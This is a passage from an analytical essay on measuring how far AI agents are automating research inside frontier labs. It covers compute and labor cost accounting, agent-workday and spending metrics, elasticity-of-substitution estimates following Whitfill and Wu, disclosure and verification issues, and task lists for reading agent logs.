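A model that needed 10^25 operations would take 11 million chip-hours at 25% utilization, on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $22 million. With utilization between 15% and 35% and prices between $1.50 and $3, the cost could range from $12 million to $56 million.

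Denain and Wu found that final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million of R&D compute and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, whose cost they could only place between $5 million and $51 million. The Z.ai figure covers computing services the company bought from others but not its own hardware. Still, the final run was a minority of R&D compute at all three companies, so anyone who measures research spending by the cost of a released model will miss most of it.

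Media reports put OpenAI's 2025 spending on cloud compute at $16 billion, and the company's disclosures about electric power provide a check on that number. Epoch AI estimates from the power capacity of OpenAI's data centers that the company had the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If the number grew at a steady percentage rate, it averaged about 900,000 over the year, or 7.9 billion chip-hours. The reported spending then works out to $2.03 per chip-hour, which is well within the range of market prices, so the two unrelated sources agree on the total. But neither shows how much of it went to research, and the total is growing fast. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

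In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million for all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. This figure too includes the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI's breakdown of operating expenses at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai lists staff costs separately for MiniMax and Z.ai but not for Anthropic, for lack of data. Denain and Wu hoped that stock-market listings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would bring better figures. Anthropic has since gone public, but income statements normally combine researchers' pay and the compute they use in a single line for R&D expense, so even audited accounts may not show how much went to each.

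### Counting AI labor

Most of the public data on AI labor inside a lab comes from OpenAI. In mid-August 2026, its median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of inference a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. By October, the median had reached $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The median thus doubled twice in about two months, which fits Epoch AI's finding that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month.

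Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year, less than half the company's average stock pay. The researcher at the 90th percentile in August was already using agents at a rate of $1.75 million a year.

Budgeting requires the mean, which is far above the median when use is this uneven. If spending in August followed a log-normal distribution (a common shape for skewed data) that fits the two published points, the mean was about $3,800 a day, six times the median. In that case, multiplying the median by the number of researchers would leave out five sixths of the cost.

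OpenAI also reports AI labor in agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of an agent running. Before June, total agent runtime in its research organization was lower than total human labor. In mid-August, the organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. By October, the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day.

An agent-workday measures how long software runs, so this figure does not mean that every researcher has gained nearly six colleagues. In October, agents completed, without anyone stepping in, 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and runtime includes the time spent on the failures. It also includes the time several agents spend attempting the same problem in parallel, or an agent spends watching a training run overnight. Better models can even lower the measure. If a new model does the same work in half the time,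 the lab gets the same AI labor from half as many agent-workdays.

In a lab with 1,000 researchers, the August ratio would mean 3,100 agent-workdays a day. The ratio doesn't measure how much each agent-workday is worth. If each is worth a tenth of a researcher's day, the agents add the equivalent of 310 researchers, and if each is worth half a day, they add 1,550.

AI labor can also be counted in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces. OpenAI did this and found that median use in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. But a model that reasons at greater length uses more tokens for the same task. A lab could instead add up the time people would have needed for the tasks that agents finish. This is closer to the task model's researcher-equivalents, but it can overstate the value of the work. If nobody would have spent three hours on a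 task without agents, it isn't worth three hours of a researcher's pay.

OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would trade for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%. If a team of ten would do as well with six people and agents, the agents make each of those six about 1.7 times as productive. This exchange rate is more useful than runtime, but it is based on opinions about a hypothetical trade. It also values all of a team's agents together, whereas a lab usually chooses between a few more agents and one more hire.

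There is less information on how much of a lab's research compute the agents use. OpenAI says the share going to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. That growth alone doesn't establish the final share, but the share must have started below 1%, since it can't exceed 100%. If it ended at 10%, it started at 0.1%.

Anthropic estimated that AI-driven R&D made up about 12% of its R&D compute in the week of July 13–20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. This is a figure for one week, so it doesn't show how fast the share is growing. The label "AI-driven R&D" could cover the experiments that agents launch as well as the inference that runs the agents, so the figure isn't necessarily a measure of AI labor. If half of that compute went to experiments, running the agents would use about 6% of R&D compute.

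### From cost shares to output elasticities

Economists care about cost shares because, under certain conditions, they show how much each input contributes to output. The output elasticity of an input is the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1% and the others stay the same. Suppose a lab produces research Y at the lowest possible cost from inputs in quantities x_i, and can buy as much of each as it wants at a price p_i. Let F_i be the marginal product of input i. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on each input adds the same amount of research, since otherwise the lab could save money by moving a dollar from one to another. This means that

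p_i = λ·F_i

where λ is the cost of one more unit of research. Multiplying both sides by x_i gives the spending on that input:

p_i·x_i = λ·F_i·x_i = λ·Y·ε_i, where ε_i = F_i·x_i / Y is its output elasticity.

Total spending is the sum of these terms, or λ·Y times the sum of all the elasticities. Dividing the spending on one input by the total gives its cost share:

s_i = ε_i / (sum of all the elasticities).

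With constant returns to scale, the elasticities add up to 1, so each input's cost share equals its output elasticity. The estimated contribution of agents therefore depends on the accounting method. Under the first method in the earlier table, 1% more AI labor would add 0.11% to the lab's research output, compared with 0.29% under the fourth.

If returns to scale are not constant, spending shares give only the ratio of the elasticities. A lab that spends equally on labor and compute might have an elasticity of 0.5 for each or 0.4 for each. If both are 0.4, doubling both inputs would multiply research output by only 1.74.

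The assumption that the lab has found its cheapest mix of inputs is harder to defend. OpenAI's median agent spending quadrupled between mid-August and October. Either agents became far more useful in those two months, or researchers were still learning how much to use them and agents' share of costs in August understated what they could contribute. Labs also sign compute contracts years ahead and need months to hire people, so their current mix partly reflects old forecasts.

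The recorded price of labor can also differ from the cost that guides decisions about how much to use. Researchers who aren't charged for agents may run them well past the point where the extra work is worth the chips, and then the cost share of AI labor overstates its elasticity. If the lab rations chips instead, an extra hour is worth more than its price and the share understates the elasticity. The human share is likewise too low when the lab can't hire as many good researchers as it would like at the going rate. But a lab may also pay a star researcher partly to keep that person away from a competitor, which raises the human share without adding to research.

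Even when all the conditions hold, a cost share only measures the effect of a small increase in an input from the current mix. It doesn't measure σ, which describes how the mix responds to prices.

### GovAI's organizational metrics

Chan and colleagues, most of whom did the work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), propose three metrics that come directly from accounts like these. Researcher headcount is the number of people who do research. Compute distribution is how a company divides its compute among uses, and capital share is the fraction of R&D spending that goes to capital, which for an AI lab mainly means compute. They consider all three relatively easy for companies to track. They propose a broad set of metrics because none of them tracks automation perfectly. The table shows what else could cause the changes one would expect if AI replaced researchers, and what could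 hide those changes.

| Metric | Movement expected from replacement | Other possible causes | What could hide replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher headcount | Falls | Budget cuts, departures to rivals, use of contractors | Growing budgets, new work supervising agents |
| Compute distribution | More research compute goes to agents | Longer reasoning per task, wasteful use, limits on experiments | Models that need less compute per task, more experiments launched by agents |
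| Capital share | Rises | Larger experiments, higher chip prices | Rising pay, especially in stock |

Capital share is the weakest of the three for judging substitution because it combines experimental compute with AI labor. In the first row of the earlier table, the lab spends $2 billion on people, $2 billion on experiments and $0.5 billion on agents, so its capital share, excluding final training runs, is 56%. If the lab doubles its spending on experiments and keeps all its researchers, they have more compute to work with and the capital share rises to 69%. The share also rises to 69% if the lab instead dismisses 30% of its researchers and spends the savings on agents.

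The other two metrics together distinguish the cases. Headcount stays at 1,000 in the first case and drops to 700 in the second. The agents' share of research compute starts at 20%, then falls to 11% in the first case and rises to 35% in the second. A report on capital share should therefore list experimental compute and inference for research separately.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive because of AI has a strong incentive to buy proportionally more R&D compute. Faster researchers have more ideas to test. Part of the effect of AI labor would then appear as spending on experiments, and the agents' share of compute could stay flat while their influence grew.

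The distribution of compute can shift for reasons unrelated to productivity. On August 7, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model after finding signs that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analyzed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. In July, OpenAI had also temporarily shut down the service it used for reinforcement learning, which reduced the compute going to that training. An analyst who saw only the compute shares might have concluded that agents were replacing experiments. A single week of data, such as Anthropic's from July, is weak evidence of a trend.

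Headcount is the easiest of the metrics to observe and the easiest to misread. A rise doesn't refute replacement, since the budget may have grown too:

researchers = research budget × human cost share / pay per researcher.

Suppose a lab's research budget quadruples in a year, pay per researcher stays the same, and the number of researchers grows two and a half times. The human cost share has then fallen by 37.5%. If the lab had kept its old spending mix, it would have four times as many researchers. Agents may be doing the work those additional researchers would have done, even though nobody lost a job and the lab is hiring quickly.

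The falling share doesn't prove replacement either. Epoch AI estimates that frontier labs' staff grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. OpenAI's chip capacity grew about fourfold a year over the same period, so computing power per employee rose. Agents can hardly have been the main cause, since the median OpenAI researcher still made only modest use of them at the start of 2026. Labs had other reasons to buy chips, including larger training runs and more customers.

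The kinds of people a lab hires are more informative than the number, because if AI replaces researchers, hiring should shift toward the tasks that agents can't do. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of job postings from Anthropic and OpenAI that might show such a shift. Postings are an imperfect record of hiring, since one posting can fill many positions.

### Disclosure and verification

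A company that sells agents has reason to make its own use of them look impressive, and runtime and list prices help because they produce large numbers without showing what the agents achieved. In an essay on what businesses can now afford to do, OpenAI repeats the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday as evidence that cheaper and better AI makes more work worth doing. The incentive doesn't make the figures false, and OpenAI itself warns that activity measures are hard to interpret and says that its usage data miss some of the tools researchers use.

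Labs also have reasons to report too little. Competitors could use a precise breakdown to see which kinds of research a lab is prioritizing. And if regulators or a lab's own safety policy impose obligations once automation reaches a certain level, the lab benefits from reporting a lower level, for example by classifying agents' inference as ordinary engineering costs. Even two numbers from the same company can be biased in opposite directions, so it is safer to compare figures that use the same definition over time.

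Secrecy also limits outside assessments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers can tell where the public argument is missing evidence but can't examine that evidence themselves.

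Some checks don't need a lab's cooperation. Outsiders can use power capacity, chip prices and reported spending to set limits on a lab's total compute, as in the calculation for OpenAI above. Chan and colleagues suggest that third parties estimate compute distribution and headcount from public sources. These methods work much better for totals than for the division of compute between experiments and agents, because the same chips can run either and outsiders can't tell which.

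Measuring how a lab divides its resources among people, experiments and AI labor requires access to internal records. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting of compute distribution and capital share, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. Publishing only totals would protect each lab's plans but hide differences between labs, which may be the best evidence on substitution. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three public metrics. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, who would monitor such metrics with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

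An evaluator with that access could start from the cloud providers' invoices, which show the total number of chip-hours the lab paid for. The logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips should add up to the same total, apart from idle time. The evaluator could then draw a random sample of jobs, read what each was for, and compare the result with the lab's own categories. Usage records for internal accounts would show how many tokens agents produced, and payroll records would show how much human labor each team used. Most disputes would probably concern jobs with more than one purpose, such as a reinforcement learning run that tests a new method and also improves a model the lab intends to release. The lab and the evaluator should agree on rules for such jobs before either sees the totals.

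## Estimating the elasticity of substitution from prices and quantities

Cost shares don't reveal σ, so an analyst has to observe how a lab changes its mix of inputs when relative prices change. Economists have done this for machines and factory workers for decades. Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt for AI labs, but they studied substitution between experimental compute and people rather than between AI labor and people. This section works through their attempt because an estimate for AI labor would use the same method and run into most of the same problems.

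### The estimating equation

A lab produces research with L people, each paid w, and K units of experimental compute, which cost r each. The production function is CES, with a weight γ on compute. If the lab minimizes its costs, the ratio of the marginal products equals the ratio of the prices:

[γ/(1 − γ)] · (K/L)^(−1/σ) = r/w

Solving for K/L and taking logarithms gives

ln(K/L) = σ·ln(w/r) + σ·ln(γ/(1 − γ)).

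If γ is constant, the last term is too, so a plot of the log of compute per person against the log of the relative wage should be a straight line with slope σ.

A major advantage of the equation is that it does not require a measure of research output. It also applies whether or not the lab chose the right amount of research, and however it divided its other chips between training and serving customers, provided it produced that research at the lowest cost.

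### Four labs, two answers

Whitfill and Wu collected yearly data on Google DeepMind (2014–2024), OpenAI (2016–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and the Chinese company DeepSeek (2023–2024). They report 27 observations, although those years add up to 25. Few of the numbers come directly from the companies:

- **People.** Headcounts come from the data provider PitchBook and include all staff. This does no harm if researchers' share of the staff stayed constant.
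- **Wages.** Financial statements cover DeepMind until 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. For the rest, Whitfill and Wu used job postings, salary websites and news reports, and assumed that salary always makes up 40% of total pay.
- **Price of compute.** This is the rental price per arithmetic operation of the chips each company was probably using that year.
- **Training compute.** They added up Epoch AI's estimates for each company's notable models. If a company released no major model in a year, they repeated the previous year's figure.
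- **Experimental compute.** They set this at one third of training compute for every company and year, because the news outlet The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

The regression gives each company its own constant, so the estimate comes from changes within each company over time. The estimated σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which rises to 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. That would make compute and people gross substitutes.

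This baseline treats a given amount of compute as equally useful for research in 2014 and 2024. But as a lab's best models grow, its experiments may have to grow too, since a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can afford,

E = x·K/T,

where T is training compute and x measures how far researchers can extrapolate from small tests. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is informative enough, x is 1,000. The price of one such experiment is r·T/x. The same steps as before lead to

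ln(K/L) = constant + σ·ln(w/r) + (1 − σ)·ln T.

This equation gives an estimated σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that labs need people and experiments in fixed proportions.

Both versions assume that AI contributed no cognitive labor during these years, so neither estimate is evidence about whether AI agents can replace researchers. Whitfill and Wu consider the assumption very defensible up to 2023 and borderline for 2024.

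### Why the estimates disagree

A simplified lab with a constant headcount shows where the difference comes from. Over the period, wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, and experimental compute per person rises 380-fold. The baseline equation gives

σ = ln 380 / ln 10 = 2.58.

Suppose training compute also rose 380-fold. Each near-frontier experiment then needs 380 times as much compute, at a tenth of the old price relative to wages, so it costs 38 times as much relative to a researcher. The number of experiments per researcher hasn't changed despite this large change in relative price, so σ is zero.

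The same history therefore supports both answers, depending on whether we treat labs as buying computing operations, which became cheap, or large experiments, which became expensive. In an intermediate case, if better algorithms let researchers learn ten times as much from each operation, useful compute per person rose 3,800-fold and its relative price fell 100-fold, which gives a σ of 1.79. Data on chips and salaries can't determine which unit is right, because that depends on how well small experiments predict results at full scale.

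The assumption that experimental compute is always a third of training compute is a bigger problem. In Epoch AI's estimate for 2024, discussed in the previous section, OpenAI had about nine times as much compute for everything else as for final training runs. If all of that went to experiments, the assumed ratio is too low by a factor of 27. An error of the same factor every year would change only the regression's constant, but an error that varies over time would change the estimate of σ. The table shows how a change in the true ratio over the period would affect the result for the simplified lab.

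| Ratio of experimental to training compute | Growth in experimental compute per person | σ, baseline | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to a third of its old level | 127-fold | 2.10 | 0.30 |
| Stays the same | 380-fold | 2.58 | 0 |
| Triples | 1,140-fold | 3.06 | −0.30 |

The second version suffers more because a constant ratio means a constant number of near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this estimate "could be badly wrong" for that reason. With K fixed at a third of T, the log of training compute appears on both sides of the equation, and only headcount is left to explain. The estimate of −0.10 means that, for a given amount of training compute, a lab's headcount hardly varied with the relative wage. Having training compute on both sides also helps explain why the regression accounts for 98% of the variation in the data, which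 would otherwise suggest a remarkably good fit.

The same problem undermines a test that might have decided between the versions. Whitfill and Wu argue that if the baseline were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the coefficient on the relative wage. The coefficient changes drastically, but in these data it would do so even if the baseline were true, because training compute is three times the compute figure that the regression is meant to explain.

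The σ of zero in the example depends on headcount staying flat. If headcount had grown tenfold while compute per person still rose 380-fold and the ratio of experimental to training compute stayed constant, the second equation would give a σ of 0.39. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and add that nobody knows whether the need for experimental compute rises with training compute.

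### Few labs and moving prices

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different samples and measures. The elasticity estimate from the second version stayed near or below zero throughout, but the baseline estimate was less stable than their description of the results as "qualitatively similar" suggests.

| Sample or method | Observations | σ, baseline | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 27 | 2.58 | 0.34 |
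| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | 0.45 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | 0.56 |
| 2020 onward | 16 | 1.49 | 0.67 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 | 0.10 |

The estimate in the last row is below 1, which would make compute and people complements in the baseline too. The estimate for 2020 onward, the period most like the present, is less than one standard error from 1.

The standard errors are probably too small as well. Whitfill and Wu cluster them by company to allow for correlation between one company's figures in different years, but this method works poorly with only four companies. All four also buy similar chips in the same world market, so the data contain far fewer than 27 independent price changes. For most of the period compute became cheaper, wages rose and labs grew, so anything else that changed steadily over the decade could account for part of the slope. Economists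 would normally remove such common trends by giving each year its own constant, but with 27 observations from four companies over 11 years, that would leave little variation from which to estimate the slope.

If stock became a larger part of compensation, for example, assuming that salary is a constant share of compensation would understate how much wages rose. In the simplified lab, if the relative wage rose 30-fold instead of tenfold, the baseline σ would fall from 2.58 to 1.75.

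Prices also respond to what labs do, a problem that economists call simultaneity. A lab that becomes better at using compute may buy more of it per person and also pay its people more, because each one has become more productive. The data would then show high wages alongside high compute per person even if the lab never substituted compute for people, and the estimate of σ would be too high. The estimate can also be biased downward, because when labs all want more chips at once, as in 2026, chip prices rise while compute per person is rising.

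Whitfill and Wu tried to deal with this by using only the part of the relative wage that they could predict from local pay for skilled workers. They argue that general pay in a city affects what a lab must offer but shouldn't directly affect how the lab does research. The estimates barely changed, at 2.77 for the baseline and 0.13 for near-frontier experiments. But local pay predicts the relative wage only weakly in the near-frontier version, where the F-statistic is 9.9, just under the minimum of 10 that economists often use. Local pay also mostly rose over the decade, like everything else in the data, so using it doesn't solve the problem of common trends.

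Long compute contracts and slow hiring also delay a lab's response to prices. Suppose the true σ is 1.5 but a lab makes only 40% of the desired change in the first year after a price change. Data from that year would give a σ of 0.6, so inputs that are substitutes in the long run would look like complements.

### The equation for AI labor

For AI labor and people, the task model supplies the estimating equation. Let X be the quantity of AI labor in researcher-equivalents and p its price. Applying cost minimization to Tadepalli's production function gives

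ln(X/L) = σ·ln(w/p) + ln(α/(1 − α)),

where α is again the automated task share. Subtracting ln(w/p) from both sides turns the quantities into spending, which is easier to observe:

ln(pX/wL) = (σ − 1)·ln(w/p) + ln(α/(1 − α)).

The equation applies as long as AI labor equivalent to one researcher costs less than a researcher. At equal prices, a lab would be indifferent between using people and agents on automated tasks, so σ couldn't be inferred from the mix of the two.

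In Whitfill and Wu's regression, the constant is a nuisance parameter that stays fixed over time for each company. Here, a term that depends on α replaces the constant, and it rises whenever agents learn to do new tasks. New models usually make existing work cheaper and new work possible at the same time, so the two terms on the right-hand side tend to move together.

A hypothetical lab employs 100 researchers at $2 million a year each, or $200 million in total. It also uses 50 researcher-equivalents of AI labor at $500,000 each, or $25 million. A year later, human pay and headcount are the same, but the lab uses 400 researcher-equivalents of AI labor at $125,000 each, or $50 million. Relative to human labor, the price of AI labor has fallen by a factor of four and spending on it has doubled.

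One explanation is that the tasks AI can do have stayed the same and the lab has responded to the lower price. Spending then changes by a factor of 4^(σ − 1). For this factor to equal 2, σ must be 1.5, so AI labor and people are gross substitutes.

Alternatively, σ could be 0.5 and α could have risen from 20% to 50%. With a σ of 0.5, the lower price alone would have halved relative spending. But the rise in α would have increased α/(1 − α) fourfold, from 0.25 to 1, so relative spending would still have doubled. The two explanations fit the accounts equally well before and after the change, but they have very different implications.

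| | σ = 1.5, same tasks | σ = 0.5, α rises from 20% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in research capacity over the year | 37% | 130% |
| Further growth from eight times as much AI labor, with no new tasks | 73% | 21% |
| Further growth from unlimited AI labor, with no new tasks | Unlimited | 25% |
| AI spending relative to human pay after another fourfold price fall, with no new tasks | Doubles | Halves |

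A forecaster who accepts the first explanation would expect cheaper agents to keep accelerating research with the same 100 people. Under the second, nearly all further progress has to come from agents learning new tasks. Intermediate cases also fit (σ is 1 if α rose from 11% to 20%), so we can't tell from the accounts alone whether σ is above or below 1.

### Breaking the tie

Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978), in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change*, proved that data over time on output, inputs and marginal products cannot identify σ if technology is free to favor one input over another. In the example, even perfect data on research output wouldn't identify σ. If capacity grew by 130%, σ could be 0.5, or it could be 1.5 and something unrelated to the mix of inputs, such as better software tools, could have made everyone 68% more productive.

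One solution is to assume that technology changes in some regular way. León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman took this approach in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change* (2010), using simulated economies with a known σ. They found that estimating the production function together with the cost-minimization conditions works better than estimating a single equation. It works better still with "normalization," which measures every variable relative to a base period so that the weights in the production function match that period's cost shares. For an AI lab, this would mean adding a measure of research output to the spending data and estimating one σ that fits both.

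León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2012) showed that a wrong assumption about technical progress can substantially bias the estimate of σ. A smooth trend is a reasonable assumption for an economy over fifty years, but in a lab, α may jump in the week a new model arrives and then barely change for months. Even if α did follow a smooth trend, the regression couldn't separate its effect from that of the price of AI labor if the price followed one too.

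It would be better to measure α directly. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 categories of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how automated each one is, but has published only aggregate shares. With ratings from two dates, α would be known in the example. The ratings would need to be accurate, though. If α rose to 50% but the ratings put it at 40%, the estimate of σ would be 0.79 instead of 0.5. The ratings would also have to measure what agents can do, not what they currently do, since current use depends partly on price.

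Another solution is to find price changes unrelated to what models can do. If the rent on chips rises by 30% while the lab keeps using the same model, AI labor becomes 30% more expensive and α stays the same. AI spending relative to pay would then rise by 14% if σ is 0.5 and fall by 12% if σ is 1.5, so even a rough estimate would show whether the elasticity is above or below 1. Chip prices did rise by about that much in 2026, but partly because labs wanted more agents, so a supply disruption would be a cleaner test. The increase would also have to affect the lab's decisions, which it may not if the lab has a long-term contract or doesn't charge its teams for compute. Deliberately varying teams' access to agents would avoid most of these difficulties.

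The price of AI labor is hard to measure. The equation requires the price of a fixed amount of useful work, which prices per token or per chip-hour don't provide. Tadepalli cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed score on a science benchmark falls 3.2-fold a year, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. But the market price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level. If AI spending relative to pay doubled in a year with no new tasks, a 3.2-fold fall in price would imply a σ of 1.59, while a 900-fold fall would imply 1.10.

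A simple estimate can go far wrong, as the fourfold rise in the median OpenAI researcher's agent spending between mid-August and October shows. If the price of AI labor was falling 3.2-fold a year, it fell by about 18% over those two months. With constant pay and no new tasks, σ would have to be about 8 to explain the rise in spending. With a σ of 0.5, α would have had to rise from, say, 20% to 52%. Neither seems likely in two months. More probably, the lab was far from the cost-minimizing mix that the equation assumes.

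### Borrowed elasticities

Nobody has estimated σ for AI labor and researchers, so forecasters borrow values from elsewhere in the economy. The most contested borrowed value is the one used for cognitive labor and compute. Epoch AI's researchers cited a 2014 study by the economists Oberfield and Raval, which estimated an elasticity of 0.7 between capital and labor in US manufacturing. The Epoch AI researchers argued that a similar value for cognitive labor and compute would soon halt any acceleration that relied on software alone. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites a range of 0.5 to 0.7 from later work by Oberfield and Raval, but notes that such estimates are for traditional capital, not AI.

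With a σ below 1, fixed compute and equal weights, unlimited cognitive labor can multiply the pace of progress by at most

2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The ceiling is 2 for a σ of 0.5, about 5 for 0.7, about 32 for 0.83 and more than 1,000 for 0.91, so when σ is near 1, a small difference in it changes the ceiling greatly.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that the elasticity for AI research is higher than the manufacturing estimates, most likely between 0.83 and 1. Factories in those studies had limited time to reorganize, and estimates over longer periods tend to be higher because firms find new ways to produce with the inputs they have. AI systems that think quickly might reorganize a lab in days or weeks. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey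 of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one.

Davidson also points out that the ratio of labor to capital in such studies often varies by only about a factor of two, whereas forecasts about AI involve increases of many orders of magnitude. To show how serious this problem is, the table uses the CES formula to calculate research output, relative to its starting level, when cognitive labor grows and compute stays fixed.

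| Growth in cognitive labor | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.38 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Hundredfold | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | Unlimited |

After a doubling, the three cases differ by about 2%, which is far too little to detect in data on research output. Price data can still reveal σ within that range, but σ may not stay the same outside it.

Davidson's most direct argument is that the low ceilings are implausible. With abundant cognitive labor, a lab could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop unpromising ones early and optimize all of its software. After thinking this through and talking to AI researchers, he concludes that a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 is somewhat implausible. These figures are informed judgments rather than measurements, and he grants that a skeptic could accept a low ceiling.

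The past growth of compute is another reason to doubt a low σ. Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by many orders of magnitude, and the number of researchers by far fewer. The CES formula is symmetric, so if σ were 0.7, research output should also have approached a ceiling as compute grew, with each additional chip adding almost nothing. Labs should also have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it became cheaper, but they did not. In the simplified lab, a σ of 0.7 and a tenfold fall in the relative price of compute would have raised compute per person fivefold and halved spending on compute relative to pay.

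This is a good argument against a low σ for raw compute, but it isn't independent of Whitfill and Wu's baseline, which relies on the same history. Neither covers the case where near-frontier experiments are the real input. In that case, labs needed vastly more compute just to keep running the same number of them, and a low σ fits the history quite well. Forethought replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has therefore fallen over ten years, yet algorithms have not improved more slowly. This is fairly strong evidence that such experiments haven't been a hard limit so far, but weaker evidence about a single lab, whose own compute may have grown as fast as its largest training run.

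A σ of 1 or more would remove the ceiling but wouldn't guarantee that progress accelerates. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute accounts for 59% to 75% of research spending at a frontier lab. If σ is 1 and compute's share is two thirds, the exponent on cognitive labor is one third, so ten times as much cognitive labor raises research output only 2.2-fold. On their estimates, an exponent this low is enough to stop AI progress from sustaining its own acceleration without more compute. If σ is below 1, according to Whitfill and Wu, explosive growth would require past discoveries to make new ones so much easier that human researchers alone could also produce explosive growth. They consider this fairly implausible.

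The borrowed value of σ for AI labor and people matters little in Tadepalli's forecast. Uncertainty about σ accounts for only 2% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress becomes self-sustaining, compared with 45% for the rate at which AI becomes more efficient. At the paper's central estimates, agents learn new tasks fast enough for progress to become self-sustaining even if σ is zero. But the simulations only consider values from 0 to 0.83, so the 2% leaves out the possibility that AI labor and researchers are gross substitutes, as they would be at the σ of 1.5 that fits the accounts in the earlier example.

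Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy alternative to borrowing an estimate: ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If researchers and compute have equal weights, doubling the researchers would raise output by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2. Few managers could guess precisely enough to distinguish the two. With ten times the researchers, the gains would be 82% and 333%, which are easier to tell apart, but no manager has seen a change that large with everything else held fixed.

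## Reading the logs of what AI agents do

The accounts in the previous section fit two opposite values of σ because the automated task share, α, was unknown. A lab can measure α more directly from its agents' logs, which record what a person asked for, what the agent did and how the person responded. For each task i on a fixed list, the analyst needs the fraction d_i of the work that people hand to agents, the fraction s_i of that work that agents finish without help, and a weight w_i for the task's importance. If the weights add up to 1, the share of research that agents do alone is

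Σ w_i · d_i · s_i.

This is a lower limit on α, because α also counts work that agents could do but nobody gives them. People mostly delegate work they expect to go well, so agents would probably do no better on the rest. That makes Σ w_i · s_i a reasonable upper limit. If people delegate 60% of a task and agents finish 46% of the delegated work without help, agents can do between 28% and 46% of the task.

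### A list of research tasks

Economists who study automation usually take their lists of tasks from O\*NET, a US government database that describes about 1,000 jobs. Anthropic, for example, used it to group 100,000 conversations with Claude and estimate how long people would have needed for each task. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) argues that the database is too coarse for an AI lab. Its closest match to a lab researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists," and the first of that job's 15 tasks is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software." Almost anything an agent does in a lab fits that description, so the classification would barely change as agents moved from fixing bugs to running experiments.

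Epoch AI's own list, published in June 2026, has more than sixty tasks in six phases:

- decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources;
- design research ideas and engineering specifications;
- build code and datasets;
- run training and tests, and keep the hardware and services working;
- analyze experiments, models and outside work;
- communicate findings, feedback and decisions.

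Epoch AI split a task whenever AI might take over its parts at very different times. In the "run" phase, for example, watching training runs and maintaining large clusters of chips are separate tasks. The list is especially detailed for tasks that require "taste," such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how well AI can do them.

### Which scores mean replacement

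Epoch AI also rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The last column of the table shows how the scores relate to the distinction between tools and replacements.

| Score | What AI does | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | No effect |
| 1 | Helps now and then, for example with lookups or polishing text | Tool |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task while a person drives and reviews everything | Tool |
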